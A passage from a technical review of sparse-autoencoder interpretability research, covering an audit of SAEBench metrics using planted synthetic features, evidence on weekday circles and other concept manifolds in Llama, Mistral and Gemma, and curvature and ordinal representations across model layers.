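In May 2026 Chanin used the planted features in the opposite direction, to audit the metrics that researchers apply to language-model SAEs. The metrics come from SAEBench, the standard test suite, and three of them have a synthetic equivalent:

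- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class suffers.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and checks whether switching off the gender latents removes the bias.

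Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five kinds at seven L0 values each. He scored them on 92 probing tasks, 60 groups of sibling features for TPP, and about ten pairs of features for SCR. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as the MCC or the F1. As a control, he included features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for. A good score on these features would be suspicious. The table gives the rank correlations with the MCC, and its probing rows use tasks with a single feature.

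| Metric | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing passes, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probing scores also track the MCC more closely than they track the F1, because the classifier can set its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often can still score well.

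TPP fails because its scores at the usual setting of 10 latents are unrelated to the MCC, and at every setting they track the control features better than the features the SAEs had learned. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but even at that setting a perfect SAE, built from the planted features themselves, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs got worse SCR scores. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

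The audit is somewhat circular because it uses SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench, while the case for SynthSAEBench rests partly on SAEBench scores. Its results also depend on the details of the synthetic data. When Chanin varied those details, the correlation for SCR at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

The audit also includes checks on Gemma 2 2B that need no planted features. With 500 latents, both TPP and SCR fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made an SAE worse. When Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds, TPP with 50 latents varied by 23%, compared with 0.3% for sparse probing with five latents. A version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five was the most reliable metric, though even it did not separate similar Matryoshka SAEs well. Chanin also notes that Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random features could match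 trained ones on sparse probing in language models.

Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma beat other designs most clearly on TPP and SCR, but after the audit those results count for little. The gains in sparse probing are more credible. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 depends on a metric that Chanin left out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality. SynthSAEBench could test that metric too. Its parents and children are known, so a researcher could count how often a child's latent fires in place of its parent's and compare the result with the absorption rate that the probes give.

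## Which continuous-variable results hold in language models

Nobody can plant a manifold in a language model, but researchers can write prompts in which only one quantity changes. In the second half of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the activation vector, which has 4,096 dimensions, at the last token of each prompt at layer 19. Five of their nine variables were:

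| Variable | Example | Prompts | Shape they assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | "Today it's 75 degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
| Age | "They are 40 years old." | 99 | line |
| Day of the week | a time of day, then the day | 420 | circle |
| Year | "The date is 1987" | 199 | helix |
| Colour | a colour's numerical code | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl) |

The other variables were geographical coordinates, formality, sentence length and political bias. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, showed smooth curves and surfaces in a few dimensions.

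Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the L1 SAEs had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. By the scores they list, 16 of the 25 passed, but none of the TopK or BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents did.

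Bhalla and colleagues then selected latents one at a time, as they had for the planted manifolds, and measured how much of each manifold's variance the selected latents explained. The explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents was well above the manifold's embedding dimension. No compact group of latents accounted for the manifold, so they conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds.

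That fits the synthetic results, where dilution appeared when many latents were active. But even a good SAE would show some overshoot, because a centred circle needs at least three latents when activations can't be negative. The published curve also averages over manifolds and kinds of SAE, so it could hide a few cases of compact capture.

### A latent that fires every ten years

Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each SAE's top ten latents against the year. Most SAEs had some latents that fired only on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these plots to the tuning curves of neurons in the brain, where each neuron responds to part of a variable's range and the population covers all of it.

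A latent that fires every ten years doesn't cover a single stretch of the timeline, and it may just detect the token "7". Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the last token of the prompt is the last digit of the year.

The helix could also explain the tuning curves. If one turn of the helix spans ten years, a latent pointing perpendicular to its axis fires once per turn, and a latent pointing along the axis tracks the decade. These latents would be coordinates for the whole helix, which is closer to capture than to tiling. The tuning curves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

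Temperature looks more like tiling. Goodfire shows that a latent labelled as cold weather and its effects fires at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. But a model could represent cold weather and extreme heat as separate categories whether or not it has a continuous temperature scale.

For the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the manifold and coloured each point by its most active latent. Different latents covered different days. The TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while the L1 SAEs divided it with straight boundaries, so the shape of the regions depends partly on the SAE's design.

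### Different latents, similar geometry

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched only weakly across SAEs, and the activations on random text matched only slightly better. On points from a single manifold, however, the activations matched strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs preserve the same geometry even though they divide it among different latents.

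We would expect this if many sets of latents can represent one manifold equally well. It also follows partly from good reconstruction, because all the SAEs learned to reconstruct the same activations. Within a set of prompts, little changes except one variable, so their latents have to vary with that variable somehow. The agreement gives some support for the geometry, but it doesn't show that the language model treats the manifold as one object.

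To test whether researchers can find the right latents without knowing the manifold, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring which latents belong together, using the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Ordinary correlation and similarity between decoder directions failed to separate them.

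This test is small and easy, with only nine latents. A diluted manifold involves many more than three latents, and colours, weekdays and temperatures are not closely related. The simpler measure may have done as well because the comparison hardly tests cases where two manifolds often occur together, which is where the Ising model should have its main advantage.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method to a whole BatchTopK SAE, with 32,768 latents and 64 active at a time. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold they hadn't looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific writing, such as measurement error and imprecision. This is the most useful result for discovering manifolds, since no prompt template led to it. They still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the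 firing patterns.

### A circle or seven separate days

The best-known manifold in language models is the circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found it in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. In the small model GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups by eye. Three groups reconstructed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. In the larger Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and found circles only for the days of the week and the months.

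Decoder similarity worked in Mistral but failed for Bhalla and colleagues, possibly because the two studies compared latents differently. Engels and colleagues linked each Mistral latent to its two nearest neighbours, so a chain of similar latents could join opposite sides of a circle. Bhalla and colleagues compared only three latents per manifold, and these could easily lie far apart.

Mistral also uses its circle of weekdays to answer questions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the day on the circle during problems such as "two days from Monday", the model's answers shifted towards the answer for the new day. At layer 8, a plane found through the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels, changing the difference between the two answers' scores by an average of 2.01, compared with 2.58. When they used the same planes at layer 6, the fitted plane had almost no effect, but the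 SAE's plane still had an effect of 2.32. So a group of latents can preserve geometry that the model uses, even if no single latent shows it.

Engels and colleagues noted that the days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days, so the circle through them doesn't necessarily represent a continuous variable. They did find some evidence for continuity in Mistral, where the representation of "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

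Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more carefully in Llama 3.1 8B. They saw the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to store the time of day outside the circle.

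Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 28. The response changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, close to the output, the model's behaviour changed more smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues had reported smooth changes when they moved activations between days at layer 19, but given Gupta and colleagues' results, a smooth change in the output is weak evidence for a continuous variable. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of the seven weekday tokens caused much of the step pattern, though a weaker version remained after they removed those scores.

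Natural text gave similar results. In 32,799 short excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations for one day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. Most of this scatter arose because the preceding text shifted all seven days in the same way. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters remained.

If the day-of-the-week variable has only seven values, seven SAE latents that fire one at a time are a natural description of it. They would still fail the definition of capture, because there are seven of them and the circle's embedding dimension is two.

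However, the gaps between the points may not be completely empty. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and one of "winter" between December and January. A weekend is a more general concept than either of its days, so this looks like a small hierarchy inside the circle. Gupta and colleagues would not have seen it because they looked only at the names of the seven days in natural text.

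### Why variation in strength matters

In toy experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs stopped tiling spheres once the distance from the centre varied. As evidence that real features vary in this way, Michaud and colleagues cited Engels and colleagues' finding that the radius of the circles in GPT-2 varies with the "intensity" of the feature.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the radius varies. They wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became closer to equally likely, the activation moved from one day's position towards the centre of the circle, not around the circle towards the other day. When the days were equally likely, the radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the day was certain.

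But the shape matters as well as the variation. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as closer to a cone, because intensity has a direction of its own, outside the plane of the circle. The toy data had no such direction. A simple calculation suggests that this difference brings tiling back. Let a point on the cone at strength r and angle θ be

r(1, cos θ, sin θ)

and let a latent have the encoder direction (−t, cos θ₀, sin θ₀), with no offset. Its output before the ReLU is

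r(cos(θ − θ₀) − t)

With t = 0.707, the latent fires on a 90-degree arc at every strength, and its activation is proportional to the strength. On a flat disc, an arc this narrow needed an offset, and its width changed with the radius. On a cone, the component along the intensity direction replaces the offset and grows with the feature's strength, so the arc's width stays the same.

Adding latents on a cone can also lower the L1 penalty. If an ideal encoder reconstructs every point exactly from evenly spaced latents, the lowest possible L1 per unit of strength is 2.24 with three latents, 1.73 with four, 1.47 with eight and 1.42 with 24. It can't fall below 1.41. This reduction is possible at every strength, so the argument that varying strength prevents SAEs from tiling doesn't apply to cones.

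Part of the cone could come from the SAE. Engels and colleagues saw the cone in reconstructions from groups of latents, and a latent that fires alone always traces a straight ray from the decoder's offset. The shrinking radius that Gupta and colleagues measured in the weekday plane fits either a disc or a cone.

For days of the week and months, the distinction matters little in practice. If the cone has only seven possible directions, seven latents are enough to reach the lowest L1. A manifold can absorb thousands of latents only if the model uses many different points on it.

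### Do manifolds crowd out rare features?

Diluted coding, in which a manifold uses more latents than it needs, doesn't show that manifolds crowd out rare features. Crowding out means that the extra latents reduce the loss less on the manifold than they would by representing features the SAE missed, or at least that the missed features matter more to researchers. To establish it, someone has to find features that the SAE missed and show that it would have learned them without the manifold.

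A manifold could also take up only a small share of an SAE's latents. If it used 100, that would be 0.3% of an SAE with 32,768, and some of those 100 probably respond to other things too.

Measuring how the number of latents on a manifold grows with SAE width would be more informative. In the harmful case of the allocation model, the number on a common manifold grows in proportion to the size of the SAE, so it should roughly double when the SAE goes from 32,768 to 65,536 latents. On a manifold where the loss levels off early, it should hardly change. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of both sizes, but their averaged curve doesn't separate the two sizes.

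Michaud and colleagues tested more directly whether many latents tile one manifold, in which case neighbouring latents should have nearly the same decoder direction. They measured each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but few were very high. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97.

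Michaud and colleagues examined those latents in one SAE with about 262,000 latents. Each one's nearest neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs can't be dividing a manifold between them. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or single letters, and Michaud and colleagues wondered whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold there and then lost one latent of each pair.

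By contrast, in an SAE with 7,680 latents for the image-recognition network Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a nearly identical neighbour. This could be tiling, since vision models have natural continuous variables such as the orientation of a curve, or it could be plain duplication. The Inception SAE used an L1 penalty, which doesn't discourage duplicates, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs penalise every additional active latent.

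The Gemma result is good evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves, but weaker evidence against crowding in general. How close neighbours get depends on the manifold's dimension. If the latents are spread as evenly as possible, the number needed before neighbours reach a cosine of 0.97 is about

- 26 on a circle
- 240 on an ordinary sphere
- 5 million on a sphere in eight dimensions.

Manifolds with several intrinsic dimensions are the most likely to absorb latents without limit, but a search for near-identical neighbours would miss them. For example, 10,000 latents spread evenly over the eight-dimensional sphere would have nearest neighbours at a cosine similarity of only about 0.83. If the latents were scattered at random, the typical value would still be only about 0.94.

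### Curvature across the layers of Gemma

Zaher and colleagues tested whether SAEs do worse where activations are more curved. They compared all 844 Gemma Scope SAEs for the main activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, across all 68 layers of the two models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the SAEs got wider. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the layer's activations, using different text than they used to measure the error.

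The error fell more slowly with width in layers with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the differences between layers in how quickly the error fell, and intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%. A layer's depth also predicts much of this, since geometry changes gradually through the network. But when Zaher and colleagues left out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, geometry predicted the missing layers better than any curve based on depth. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83% of the differences in one model and 96% in the other. An earlier abstract by Zaher and colleagues reports that a relationship fitted to one model also predicted the rates in the other.

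On Zaher and colleagues' synthetic patches, by contrast, curvature affected the error remaining in the widest SAEs more than the rate of improvement. They think this remaining error explains the difference. Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two widths, so a layer whose curvature leaves a large error also appears to improve slowly.

Six layers have SAEs of enough different widths to estimate the remaining error separately. Within each model, the layers with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension had more remaining error, but this is only suggestive because it rests on three layers per model. The amount of training also varied with SAE width, which could distort the rates.

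In the allocation model, the loss depends on manifold geometry in the harmful case and on how quickly features become rare in the harmless case. Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of each layer's activations as a whole, not of separate manifolds such as days or colours, so I don't think a strong link between that geometry and the rate of improvement is enough to indicate the harmful case.

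Discrete features could produce similar measurements. The curvature estimate compares a point's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest, and it rises if a flat surface fits the larger group less well. This could happen even if every feature is a straight direction, provided that different samples contain different features, because a larger neighbourhood then mixes more combinations of them. Applying the same estimators to SynthSAEBench, where every feature is a straight direction, would show how large this effect is.

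### Tiles or categories

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for tiling in variables that come in ordered steps. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents and, for each variable, took the 20 latents whose average activation varied most with it. They called a latent selective if its average activation at any one value was more than three times its mean over all values, and monotonic if its activation only rose or only fell as the variable increased. The table gives the counts at the layer with the largest number of selective latents.

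| Variable | Number of values | Selective, 2B model | Selective, 9B model | Monotonic, 2B model | Monotonic, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Indentation of code | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of a number (powers of ten) | 9 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The results were clearest for bracket depth. In the 2B model, one latent fired at depth zero, another grew steadily more active with depth, and a third was most active at the greatest depth. For indentation and table rows, the latents mostly detected the value zero. Many latents were selective for the size of numbers, but their activations followed no orderly pattern.

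The threshold makes some of these counts hard to compare. A latent that fires equally on three of the 11 bracket depths passes the threshold, but one that fires equally on two of the six indentation levels doesn't. Bassi and Tomar also kept only latents that fired on more than 5% of tokens, which could exclude the narrowest tiles.

Even for brackets, the evidence for a tiled continuous variable is limited. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only depth zero was clearly distinct. A linear probe identified the depth correctly on only 54% of new tokens in the 2B model. Much of the pattern could therefore come from a discrete distinction between inside and outside brackets, with finer features below it.

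Jerpelea and Ananthram's planted features split across blocks even when nothing in the data was correlated, so splitting alone can't settle the matter either.

The position of the boundaries could be a better clue. If latents tile a uniform circle, SAEs trained from different random starts should divide it in different places. If the latents represent real categories, the boundaries should stay in the same places across runs, and a wider SAE should add new boundaries within the categories. The weak match between decoder directions in Llama doesn't test this, because it comes from comparing whole dictionaries across different designs. Uneven data would complicate the test, since an SAE might place its tiles on common temperatures or round numbers every time, even if the variable were continuous.
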